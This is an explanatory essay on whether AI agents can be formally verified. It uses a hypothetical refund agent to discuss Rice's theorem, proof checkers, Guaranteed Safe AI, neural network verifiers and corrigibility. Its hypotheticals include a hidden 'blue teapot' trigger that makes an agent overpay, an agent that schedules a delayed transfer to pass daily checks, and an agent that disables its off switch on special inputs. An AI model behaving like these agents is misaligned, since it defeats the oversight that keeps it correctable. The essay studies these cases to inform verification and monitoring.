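No typing rule can label an amount above $100 as capped, so every program the type system accepts follows the $100 rule. Agent A from the earlier example passes because it pays the smaller of 100 and half the claimed amount. Agent B makes identical payments, but on claims under $200 it simply pays half the claimed amount. No typing rule labels that amount as capped, so the type system rejects agent B.

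Abstract interpretation can do better by running the program on ranges of values. If the claim is under $200, half of it lies between $0 and $100. Otherwise, the payment is exactly $100. The analysis merges these into a single range from $0 to $100 and accepts agent B.

Loops are harder to analyze. Suppose an agent pays $10 in each of ten rounds. The range for its total grows from 0–10 to 0–20 to 0–30, and for some programs it would keep growing forever. To make sure it finishes, a typical analysis widens the range to "0 or more" after a few rounds. It then rejects this agent, although the agent pays exactly $100.

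Ranges also don't record how variables are related. Suppose agent C pays x dollars in cash, where x is at most 100, and gives a voucher for the remaining 100 − x. Each amount lies between 0 and 100, so a range analysis allows for a total of $200 and rejects the agent. An analysis that also tracks equations can show that the total is always $100, so it accepts the agent.

The third method, proof-carrying code, is to ship a proof with the program. The retailer's checker reads the program and generates a mathematical statement that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the $100 rule. The supplier sends a proof of this statement as a certificate, and the checker verifies it line by line, so the retailer doesn't have to trust the supplier.

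Agent D shows why this helps. It squares the claim number, divides by 4, and pays $150 if the remainder is 2 and $50 otherwise. It never pays $150, because a square always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1. A range analysis can establish only that the remainder is between 0 and 3, so it rejects the agent. The supplier's short proof is that the square of an even number 2k is 4k², and the square of an odd number 2k + 1 is 4(k² + k) + 1.

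The table adds an agent E, which searches for a contradiction in the checker's proof system and pays $200 if it finds one. All five agents keep the rule if the proof system is consistent.

| Agent | Types | Ranges | Ranges and equations | Shipped proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: smaller of 100 and half the claim | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| B: same payments, written with a branch | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
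| C: cash and a voucher | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| D: remainder of a square | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| E: search for a contradiction | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

False rejections often do little harm, since the coding assistant can rewrite agent B as agent A. They are more harmful when a good program has no simple equivalent. Gumbau Mezquita notes that an AI system that must prove each action safe can't take a safe action whose proof is longer than the checker allows.

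### Why no analysis reaches the last good program

Each column in the table accepts more agents than the one before, but for behavioural properties, Rice's theorem rules out improving the analysis until it accepts every good agent. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of the theorem for tools that verify a given statement about a program and for tools that must find such a statement themselves.

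As Baldan and colleagues showed, no decidable set can contain every program with one behaviour and no program with another. Their Theorem 4.3 extends this to other descriptions of a program, such as how fast its running time grows, if the description meets two conditions:

- Doing a fixed piece of computation first, and then running a program on the result, doesn't change the program's description.
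- There is an interpreter that can run any program in a way that matches that program's own description.

To see why, suppose a check decides a set S that contains every program with one description and none with another. Let x₁ be a program with the first description and x₀ one with the second. Consider the procedure that turns a program p into x₀ if p is in S, and into x₁ if it isn't. By a version of Kleene's recursion theorem, some program p has the same description as the program the procedure turns it into. If p is in S, it has the description of x₀, so it can't be in S. If p isn't in S, it has the description of x₁, so it must be in S.

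The errors can again be far from borderline. Suppose a check always stops and accepts only programs whose running time grows at least as fast as the cube of the input length. It must wrongly reject some programs whose running time grows exponentially. The theorem doesn't cover every description. For example, the number of variables a program uses during a run doesn't meet the first condition.

Adding one feature to a simple programming language can make an exact check impossible. Suppose programs contain only linear assignments, such as y = 100 − x, and branches that may go either way. Karr's algorithm finds linear equations between variables that always hold at each point in such a program, and Müller-Olm and Seidl proved that it finds all of them. But if programs may also test whether two variables are equal, no procedure can decide for every program whether such an equation holds. Baldan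 and colleagues show that setting a variable to zero, copying it, adding 1 and testing for equality are enough to express any computation. In practice, analyses ignore some of the tests, which keeps them sound but produces false rejections.

### Filters and forced halts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of restriction to AI models in general. They call a model aligned if it satisfies a given judge function. Despite the paper's title, they accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, and they argue that developers should instead build models whose architecture guarantees alignment. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explains how this could work.

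Developers could build a program from parts they have proved aligned, using only operations they have proved to preserve alignment when combining them. The proof about the operations is essential because parts that each follow a rule can break it together. Suppose a program must pay at most $100 per claim. One module pays up to $100 for damaged goods, and another pays up to $100 for late delivery. Each module follows the rule, but together they pay up to $200 on a claim for goods that arrived late and damaged.

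Another method is to filter the model's output. A judge function J(i, o) returns 1 if output o is acceptable for input i, and 0 otherwise. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a safe default instead. If the default were "refuse the claim", the filter would make even the blue-teapot agent safe by replacing its $5,000 payment with a refusal. The method works for any model that always halts.

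The retailer learns nothing about the model from this guarantee. It would still hold if the model output a $1 million payment for every claim, in which case the combined system would refuse everybody. It would also hold for a system that had no model and always returned the default. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the default may reduce accuracy, so the retailer needs a separate check on whether the system is useful. Some objectives also have no safe default. For example, refusing a claim could break the rule "pay every honest customer what they are due".

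The judge must also check enough of what the agent does. If it checks one payment at a time, it will accept two payments of $60 on the same claim. Melo and colleagues raise a similar problem for agents that call a language model in a loop, since a judge defined for one model output gives no guarantee about the whole loop.

Melo and colleagues propose preventing endless loops by forcing the whole agent to halt. Existing systems put a similar limit on language models, cutting off an answer after a fixed number of steps because the model might never produce the marker that ends it. Melo and colleagues say that making halting decidable also makes alignment decidable.

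That is not true in general. The refund agent that runs M for n steps on claim n always halts, but no procedure can decide for every M whether this agent keeps the $100 rule. Melo and colleagues' exhaustive check works because they also limit each input to L bits. A checker can then in principle try all 2ᴸ possible inputs, although this quickly becomes impractical as L grows.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that undecidability is a problem even for finite machines. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no procedure can confirm every rule that holds in all finite structures. He concludes that nobody can certify safety across all possible hardware configurations. But the retailer runs its agent on one configuration with known limits, and Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the question is decidable there. His objection matters mainly for a system that can expand onto more hardware with no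 limit set in advance.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The methods so far prove something about a program, while the retailer cares about what happens to its money. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of approaches that cover the world outside the program as well. A guaranteed safe system has three components, shown here for the refund agent:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. For example, it might say that the payment processor duplicates at most one transfer in a million.
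- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Here, the chance that any customer receives more than $100 on one claim must be at most 2% a year.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, which other people can audit, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose a proof shows that the agent never orders payments totaling more than $100 on one claim. If it makes 20,000 transfers a year, and each has at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being duplicated, the chance of at least one duplicate that year is at most 20,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 2%. The agent therefore meets the specification.

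The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computation. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the verifier only has to succeed on the system that developers want to deploy. It may falsely reject other safe systems because it can't produce a guarantee for them.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence in powerful AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. Better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports having a theory, but bridge engineers also had a good model of loads and materials, and critics doubt AI developers can get an equivalent model.

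In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach moves the problem instead of solving it, because developers still have to convince people that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on identifying threats directly. In the refund example, the processor might change its software and start duplicating one transfer in a thousand. The retailer should then expect about 20 duplicates a year, even though every step of the proof is still correct.

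*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that accurate data about the world would be hard to get even if they did. Dickson is therefore extremely sceptical that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, treats these two critiques as the most substantial.

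Moving the problem can still be worthwhile if it becomes easier to inspect. The retailer can test the claim about duplicates against the processor's records, but no such test exists for a model of how people will use every piece of scientific advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should overestimate possible effects where feasible, so that it doesn't have to be exact. That works for payments, but with a model in which any advice might help somebody build a weapon, only systems that give no advice would pass verification. The approach therefore seems much better suited to systems with a few well-understood actions than to general assistants.

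A comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* defends formal methods by arguing that people can design systems whose safety can be verified, and that AI will become much better at mathematics. The prediction about mathematics has held up well, as the machine-written Lean proofs of 2026 show. This makes proofs easier to find, but it doesn't supply an accurate world model.

There is little evidence about the programme's current state. One of its funders is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the proposal appeared. Longterm Wiki's *Provable / Guaranteed Safe AI*, a page from January 2026 with a machine-written summary, gives ARIA's investment as £59 million through 2028. It also says that current verification can handle networks with about a million parameters, far fewer than the largest models have. If this is roughly right,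 the programme is still far from producing a guarantee about a leading language model.

### Can a trained network be checkable?

One pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so the halting problem doesn't arise. Verifying the network is still difficult because training sets its weights without regard to whether anyone can check the result.

Consider two tiny networks that receive a requested amount x between 0 and 1,000 and decide what to pay:

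- Network 1 pays 100 − max(0, 100 − x).
- Network 2 pays max(0, x) − max(0, x − 100).

Both networks pay x when x is at most $100, and $100 when x is higher. A range analysis accepts network 1 because the network subtracts an amount that is never negative from 100. For network 2, the first term lies between 0 and 1,000 and the second between 0 and 900, so the analysis treats a payment of $1,000 as possible and rejects the network. Networks can therefore be falsely rejected, as agent B was.

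A more exact method divides the inputs into regions, each with its own linear formula for the network's output. Network 2 has two such regions. Below 100 it pays x, and from 100 upwards it pays x − (x − 100) = 100, so it satisfies the rule. Melo and colleagues recommend this kind of method over trying every input, though each additional unit can double the number of regions.

Exact verification would probably show that a trained network breaks the rule slightly. If training set the multiplier on the second term of network 2 to 0.999 instead of 1, the network would output a payment of $100.90 when x is 1,000. The simplest fix is to add a final step that caps the output at 100. Every network with this step passes, however it was trained, but the guarantee comes from the cap and covers only what the cap can measure.

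A deployed agent also calls its network repeatedly, stores information and uses other software. If nothing limits its memory or running time, it can carry out any computation, even though each pass through the network is simple. Developers can then verify the guard around the agent, or limit the agent and verify it within those limits, but neither approach proves that the network has learned the objective.

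### When the agent rewrites itself

A certificate covers one version of a program. If a refund agent can change its own code, the retailer needs to know whether the next version will still follow the rule.

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a procedure Φ that turns any program x into its next version, Φ(x). He assumes that programs with the same behaviour have next versions with the same behaviour. For a property P, say that a program's status survives if x and Φ(x) either both have P or both lack it. His Theorem 7 states that no procedure can decide for every program whether its status survives, under these conditions:

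- The silent program lacks P, and so does its next version.
- Some program that has P loses it in the next version.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "this program's status survives". The property is behavioural because of the assumption about Φ. It is nontrivial because the silent program has it and the program that loses P doesn't.

The first condition excludes the $100 rule because the silent program obeys it. But the proof needs only one program whose status stays the same and one whose status changes, so it also covers the $100 rule whenever both kinds of program exist.

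The theorem doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's stronger conclusion that, even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next change. Suppose Φ replaces every refund agent with one that pays $200 on every claim. We then know that the next version of any agent that keeps the rule now will break it. The theorem still applies, but only because we can't always tell whether an agent keeps the rule now. His own example has the same flaw. In it, P is the property of finishing on every input, and Φ produces programs that run forever on every input except 0, so every program with P loses it.

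He also concludes that a system can get lasting certification only if its behaviour has stopped changing. The payment template is a counterexample. Suppose a refund agent retrains itself every night and changes how it judges claims, but still makes all its payments through the standard routine. One proof about the routine shows that every future version will keep the $100 rule, even if the agent's behaviour never stops changing.

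Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid his theorem, with some loss of capacity for self-improvement. The refund agent loses little, because it can still change everything except the routine. As with any monitor, the retailer needs separate evidence that the agent can't edit or bypass the routine.

If no fixed guard can enforce the rule, the retailer can require a new proof with every update. Gumbau Mezquita points out that an updated system may act before anyone has certified it, and describes a remedy in which the system halts until the check finishes. But the retailer could keep the old, certified version running during the check, which would delay only the update.

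His last objection is that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor. A proof checker avoids this regress because the agent or its supplier has to find the proof, so the checker can stay small and unchanged as the agents become more capable. The retailer would still have to reject a safe update if nobody could supply a proof.

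## The cost of checking finite systems

The retailer's server has fixed memory, and its claim form accepts a limited number of characters. Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory and time, so one could object that it doesn't apply to any real computer.

This objection is correct. A deterministic program with m bits of memory, including its position in the code, has at most 2ᵐ possible states. After 2ᵐ steps on one claim, it must have either stopped or returned to an earlier state, and if it has returned, it will loop forever. If it hasn't overpaid by then, it never will. When every claim is L bits long, a checker can run the program for 2ᵐ steps on each of the 2ᴸ possible claims and always reach the right answer, but this could take impractically long.

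### Counting the cases

The trigger phrase "blue teapot" has 11 characters. The table shows how many claims a checker would have to try if it could process a billion per second, which is far faster than any language model.

| Claims to try | Number | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 characters, lower-case letters and spaces only | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ | 64 days |
| 20 characters, lower-case letters and spaces only | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 trillion years |
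| 20 characters of 8 bits each (L = 160) | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 5 × 10³¹ years |

The first search would find a blue-teapot agent if the phrase alone triggered the overpayment. But checking every 20-character prompt is already infeasible, and real claims are much longer.

Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, count a program's paths instead of its inputs. A 1,000-line program with a two-way branch every ten lines has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰, so testing every path is infeasible even for a program this short.

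A program with many cases isn't necessarily hard to verify. Suppose a refund agent asks 100 yes-or-no questions about a claim and pays $1 for each yes. It has 2¹⁰⁰ paths but never pays more than $100, and a range analysis would establish this in about 100 steps. Showing that a program is hard to verify therefore requires an argument that covers every possible method, not only trying the cases one by one.

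### A check of T steps can take T steps

Pérez-Acle gives such an argument in his Theorem 3. Suppose the retailer only asks whether an agent overpays within its first T steps. A checker D receives the agent's text and the number T, always stops, and is always right. Now write a refund agent that does the following on every claim:

1. Obtain its own text.
2. Run D on that text and the number T.
3. If D accepts, pay $200. If D rejects, stop without paying.

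If D finishes early enough for the agent to complete step 3 within T steps, D is wrong whichever answer it gives. Since D is always right, it must run too slowly for the agent to complete step 3 in time. The agent may run D more slowly than D runs by itself, so the exact bound depends on that slowdown. If each step of D takes the agent ten steps and T is a billion, D needs about 100 million steps to judge this agent.

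The agent's text is short because it only has to contain D and the number T, and a billion can be written in 30 binary digits. Doubling T adds one digit to the agent's text but roughly doubles D's running time. So no checker that is always right can run in time polynomial in the length of the agent's text and the number of digits in T.

If the checker D runs the agent for T steps, its verdict is correct for those steps. The agent is still waiting for the verdict at step T, so it hasn't overpaid, and D accepts it. If the agent keeps running, it receives the verdict and pays $200. The retailer therefore has to stop the deployed agent after T steps too, because the check doesn't cover what the agent does later.

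Pérez-Acle concludes that a check before deployment must sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer if it is to be much faster, in the worst case, than running the agent in a sandbox that blocks overpayments. Declining may be fine, since a checker that recognises the payment template can accept an agent in a fraction of a second and decline to judge all the others.

### Programs with limited memory

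The same construction gives a lower bound on the checker's memory. Suppose a checker is right about every program that uses at most m bits. If the checker needed much less than m bits, a program could run it, do the opposite of what it predicts, and still stay within m bits, so the checker would be wrong about that program. A checker that is right about every agent that fits on the retailer's server therefore needs about as much memory as the server has.

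Pérez-Acle's proof also shows that such a checker can need about 2ᵐ steps if it must judge the first 2ᵐ steps of any program, however much memory the program uses. He says the same bound holds for programs on a machine with m bits of memory, but the proof doesn't establish this. It sets T to 2ᵐ and uses the agent that runs D. That agent's text is short, but it may need far more than m bits of memory while D is running.

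Nobody has proved that checking takes exponential time for programs that stay within m bits. A checker can simulate such a program while counting its steps, which takes a lot of time but little memory. It is an open question, known as P versus PSPACE, whether every problem that can be solved with a modest amount of memory can also be solved in a modest amount of time. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no.

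Gumbau Mezquita uses this classification for his own finite result, arguing that in the worst case, checking a system in one fixed finite environment is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that needs only a polynomial amount of memory. He adds that if P and PSPACE differ, some specifications have no verification procedure faster than exponential. That doesn't follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial time, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

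### Why verifying a neural network is NP-complete

Running a neural network on one claim takes little computation, but the $100 rule covers every claim. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) relies on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues about networks made of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for input z. They showed that it is NP-complete to determine whether such a network can violate a specification made up of linear inequalities, even when the inputs are bounded.

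NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. Here, the certificate is an input to which the network assigns too high a reward, and a computer can check it by running the network once. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

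We can see why the problem is so hard by turning a logic puzzle into a refund network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each involving three different variables. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets every condition, and this is a standard NP-complete problem. The network receives one number between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It adds up two kinds of penalty:

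- For the condition "A or B or not C", the penalty is max(0, 1 − (a + b + 1 − c)). If all the inputs are 0 or 1, this is 0 when the condition holds and 1 when it fails.
- For each variable, the penalty is a − max(0, 2a − 1), which is the distance from a to the nearer of 0 and 1.

The network pays $101 minus the total penalty, or nothing if that is negative.

If the puzzle has a solution, entering it makes every penalty 0, so the network pays $101. If the puzzle has no solution, the total penalty is always at least 1, so the network never pays more than $100. This is because some condition must fail when every input is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1. Before the rounding, that condition's penalty could be less than 1 only if some of its three inputs were not exactly 0 or 1, and the penalties for those inputs make up the difference.

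So the network breaks the $100 rule exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and a fast way to verify every ReLU network would also solve every such puzzle quickly. Compliance can still be harder to prove than violation, though the contrast is milder here. A single input can prove a violation, but a proof that no input causes one may be extremely long.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all networks, so a particular network may still be easy to verify, as the one with a final cap of $100 is. Young (2025) overlooks this in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*. He reports that a simplified version of the problem of an AI system checking its own interpretation of its instructions is NP-complete, with ambiguous terms as the variables, and infers that any practical system that makes such judgements quickly must be using heuristics rather than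 complete verification. But a complete method can be fast on the instructions people actually write and slow only on others.

### What current verifiers do

Researchers compare neural network verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and ranks α,β-CROWN first. This tool combines two methods, which network 2 from earlier can illustrate. That network receives a requested amount x between $0 and $1,000 and pays max(0, x) − max(0, x − 100). A plain range analysis rejected the network because the analysis could not rule out a payment of $1,000.

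Linear bound propagation keeps track of straight-line bounds as well as ranges. The second term, max(0, x − 100), is always at least x − 100. The first term is x, so the payment is at most x − (x − 100) = 100, and the analysis accepts the network. The second term is also at least 0, but using that bound would give a limit of $1,000 again, so the tool searches for the lines that give the tightest result.

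If the best lines are still too loose, the tool uses branch and bound. It splits the problem into cases, such as x below 100 and x above 100, and computes new bounds for each. Each round of splitting can double the number of cases, so 30 rounds could produce a billion. NP-completeness suggests that any verifier will face similar exponential growth on some networks.

Each task in the competition consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A typical specification requires an image classifier to give the same answer when each pixel of a particular image changes by at most a small amount. The time limits for a set of related tasks can total at most six hours, which would allow 3.6 minutes each for 100 tasks. A tool scores 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for running out of time or giving no answer, and −150 for a wrong answer, so answering raises its expected score only if the answer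 is more than 93.75% likely to be right.

The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it. A tool that wrongly reports a network as safe can still score 10 points if no other tool finds the violation, so even this scoring is a proxy for correctness.

Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round. A network whose output is exactly $100 in theory might produce $100.00001 in practice. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking violations, so two contradictory answers about the same network could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers ran every claimed violation in one fixed software environment and counted it against other tools only if it broke the specification with no tolerance.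 They acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how the computer calculates.

The tools have become much more versatile. α,β-CROWN supports transformers, the type of network behind language models, and the 2026 benchmarks include a vision transformer. But Ladner and colleagues still call network verification an open problem. Specifications also have to be mathematical conditions on inputs and outputs, which works for a payment limit but not for "never mislead a customer".

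### Can a check be sound, complete and fast?

Agarwal combines the computational and statistical obstacles in a trilemma, arguing that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A verifier receives an AI system and either certifies it as aligned, meaning that its behaviour over all inputs scores high enough, or rejects it. The verifier is tractable if it finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system.

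A checker can combine any two of soundness, completeness and speed. Splitting a bounded network into all its cases is sound and complete but can take exponential time. Range analysis is sound and fast but rejects some networks that satisfy the property being checked. Certifying every network is complete and fast but unsound.

Agarwal's Theorem 1 states that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. For ReLU networks, the proof uses the result by Katz and colleagues and assumes P ≠ NP. For systems that can carry out any computation, it uses Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models fall under the first case because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

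The theorem covers "any non-trivial alignment property", which is too broad for networks. For example, "pays at most $100 on an empty claim" is a nontrivial property, but running the network once is enough to check it. The theorem does hold when the $100 rule must apply to every claim, as the puzzle network shows.

Agarwal's Theorem 2 states that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete. This is supposed to be a separate obstacle that would remain even if P equaled NP.

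### The threshold example

Agarwal illustrates both theorems with a simple system, which we can treat as a refund agent. It gives each claim a credibility score x between 0 and 1 and pays the claim if x exceeds a threshold θ. The scores are spread evenly, so the agent pays a fraction 1 − θ of claims. The retailer requires it to pay at least 95% of them, so θ must be at most 0.05.

An agent with a threshold of 0.04 complies, and one with a threshold of 0.06 doesn't. The two agents treat a claim differently only if its score is between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who sends no claim in that range gets the same answers from both agents, so a sound tester must reject both, including the one that complies.

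To measure the loss, suppose a tester sends n claims. Their scores divide the range from 0 to 1 into at most n + 1 gaps, so at least one gap has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. Now place the boundary between compliant and non-compliant thresholds in the middle of that gap. All agents with thresholds inside the gap give the same n answers, so a sound tester has to reject them all. The compliant ones among them fill half the gap, an interval of width at least

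1/(2(n + 1)).

With nine claims scored from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the bound is 0.05. The first gap runs from 0 to 0.1, and its midpoint, 0.05, is the retailer's actual boundary. The tester therefore rejects every compliant agent.

In this argument, the boundary is set after the tester chooses the claims. But the retailer knows its boundary is 0.05 and can send one claim with exactly that score. If the agent pays the claim, θ is below 0.05 and the agent complies. If it refuses, θ is at least 0.05 and the retailer rejects the agent. The only compliant agent this test rejects is one with a threshold of exactly 0.05.

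The bound also fails if the tester can choose each claim after seeing the previous answers. If the tester starts at 0.5 and halves the remaining range each time, it can locate the threshold within 1/512 using nine claims. Even if someone then places the boundary in the worst position, the compliant agents that the tester rejects fill an interval only 1/1,024 (about 0.001) wide, instead of 0.05.

### Reading the threshold

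A more basic problem with Theorem 2 is that its proof assumes the verifier can get information about the system only by sending it inputs. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, including its parameters. In the example, the verifier can therefore read θ and compare it with 0.05. This verifier is sound and complete because it never certifies a misaligned agent or rejects an aligned one, and it is tractable because the comparison takes almost no time. Theorem 2 is therefore false for verifiers as Agarwal defines them.

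The claim that the two obstacles are independent fails for the same reason. Agarwal says that even if P equalled NP, no verifier could distinguish the thresholds 0.04 and 0.06 without sending a claim between them, but a verifier could do so by reading the threshold. If P did equal NP, a verifier that reads the weights could also check any ReLU network against linear inequalities in polynomial time.

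Agarwal also presents a test on a small trained network as confirmation of Theorem 2. In that test, a range analysis certified part of the safe region. But a range analysis uses the network's weights rather than a finite sample of inputs, so its failure to certify the rest of the region must come from its loose bounds.

The trilemma still holds for rules like the $100 rule, assuming P and NP differ. Theorem 1 is enough to establish this, because if a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable, no verifier can have all three properties. The only remaining obstacle for verifiers that can read the system is computational.

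### What is true of black-box testing

Theorem 2 describes a tester who can't see inside the system. A retailer that rents a refund agent from another company may only be able to send it claims and look at the payments. Unless the retailer sends every possible claim, another agent could give the same answers and overpay on an untested claim, as the blue-teapot agent does. If the retailer must never accept a violator, it has to reject both agents.

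This holds for every compliant agent, so a sound black-box tester must reject all of them unless it can send every possible claim. This is stronger than Agarwal's conclusion, which is only that such a tester rejects some good systems. Choosing each claim based on earlier answers doesn't help, because the hidden violator gives the same answer as the good agent to every claim the tester sends. Limiting the tester to a finite set of claims doesn't help either, since there are already about 10⁴⁸ claims of 20 characters, too many to send.

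The argument depends on what else the retailer knows. One claim was enough for the threshold agents because the retailer knew that every agent in the class had a single threshold. If the retailer knows that an agent sends all payments through the standard routine, it may not need to test the $100 limit. With a statistical argument, black-box testing can also support the weaker conclusion that overpayments are rare among ordinary claims.

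### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and servers of every size

Gumbau Mezquita's objection that nobody can certify safety across all hardware configurations rests on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem is about first-order logic, which can express statements such as "for every step there is a later step" about the objects in a structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects and the relations between them. Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can confirm every first-order sentence that is true in all finite structures.

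The proof uses the halting problem again. For any program M, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M, with conditions such as these:

- The run starts with M in its initial state.
- Each step follows from the previous one according to M's instructions.
- At some step, M halts.

A finite structure that satisfies this sentence is a record of M halting. Such a record exists exactly when M halts, so the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts. A procedure that confirmed every such truth would confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible.

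The structures in this proof are all finite, but there is no limit on their size. The retailer's server corresponds to one structure, which a computer can check by going through its objects. If the retailer might upgrade to any server with up to a terabyte of memory, the number of cases is finite but far too large to try them all. The problem becomes undecidable again only if the guarantee has to cover servers of every possible size.

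Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI system that modifies itself needs this kind of guarantee, because nobody knows which configuration it will produce next. Even then, the theorem rules out only a procedure that confirms every true guarantee. The proof about the payment template still holds for a server of any size, because it doesn't depend on the amount of memory.

The paper is also slightly wrong about logic when it says that first-order logic "does not contain PA", meaning Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic is normally a first-order theory. However, first-order axioms can't rule out structures that satisfy all the axioms but contain objects besides the ordinary whole numbers.

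The slip may come from confusing two meanings of "complete". First-order logic is complete in the sense that any sentence true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, is incomplete in the sense of Gödel's first theorem, which means that some sentences in its language can be neither proved nor disproved from its axioms. These two facts are compatible, so the paper is wrong to present a choice between a logic with complete proofs and one that can express arithmetic. The error doesn't affect Trakhtenbrot's theorem or Gödel's.

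### Shutdown within a fixed number of steps

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies a time limit to corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's design gives an agent five separate goals, including deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth. It weights them so that no gain on the ordinary task can outweigh a loss on one of the safety goals.

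Proposition 4 states that no procedure can decide, for every possible version of such an agent that an attacker has modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, like the one for refund agents. Proposition 5 states that a randomised procedure can decide in polynomial time whether the agent stays safe for a fixed number of steps, a case Nayebi calls a "decidable island". The agent's owner can also prove the result to an auditor without revealing private details.

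How much random sampling helps in checking that an agent is safe depends on what "safe" means. Suppose a person gives the agent one yes-or-no reply at each step. If "safe" means that violations are improbable for typical replies, a checker can estimate their probability by simulating many typical conversations. If it means that no series of replies leads to a violation, the number of cases doubles with each step and passes a billion after 30. For example, an agent could disable its off switch only when the replies solve a 3-SAT puzzle. Checking all possible replies to such an agent is as hard as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, and no known randomized method does this quickly for all such puzzles.

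In the post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi recommends repeatedly verifying safety over short periods. Together, these checks can cover a long deployment if each one starts from the agent's actual state and finishes before the agent continues. But an action in one period can cause harm in a later one. A refund agent that the retailer checks every day could schedule a $5,000 transfer for the following week. No overpayment occurs that day, so the agent passes, and by the next check it may be too late to cancel the transfer. The daily specification would have to forbid scheduling such a transfer as well as making it, so the retailer would have to anticipate such delayed harms.

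## Probabilistic and approximate verification

Rice's theorem rules out a check that is right about every program, but the theorem would hardly matter in practice if a check could be right 99.9% of the time. People already rely on bridges, vaccines and bank clerks without being certain they won't fail. Similarly, a retailer that handles 20,000 claims a year might accept a refund agent that overpays on one claim in 1,000, because 20 modest overpayments cost less than hiring someone to prevent them.

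Whether this objection works depends on what the 99.9% is a percentage of. It could mean any of these:

- Coin flips: on every program, a randomised checker gives the right verdict in 99.9% of its runs.
- Claims: one particular agent handles 99.9% of the claims it receives correctly.
- Programs: the checker is right about 99.9% of programs drawn at random.
- Degrees of belief: somebody is 99.9% sure that one particular agent never overpays.

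### A checker that flips coins

Moser and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that no randomised checker for their score can always stop and, for every refund agent, give the right verdict at least two times in three. The same proof covers the $100 rule. If such a checker existed, the retailer could run it 101 times, take the majority verdict and be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

Each run of the checker follows a path through a tree that branches at every coin flip. An infinite tree with two branches at each fork would contain an endless path (König's lemma), but every path here ends, so the tree is finite. An ordinary program can therefore follow every path, add up the probabilities of those that end in "accept", then accept the agent if the total is at least 50% and reject it otherwise. If the checker flips three coins and accepts on six of the eight outcomes, the total is 75%,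 so the program accepts the agent. The program uses no randomness, always stops and is always right, which contradicts Rice's theorem.

This proof doesn't cover a checker that keeps flipping a coin until it gets heads, because it could flip tails forever. De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro dealt with this case in 1956, as Moser and colleagues note. A program can follow the checker's shorter paths first and add up the probability of each verdict. The right verdict has a probability of more than 50%, so its total eventually passes 50%, while the wrong verdict's total never does. This argument requires only that the checker be more likely right than wrong on every program, so an error rate of 49% on every program is as impossible as one of 1%.

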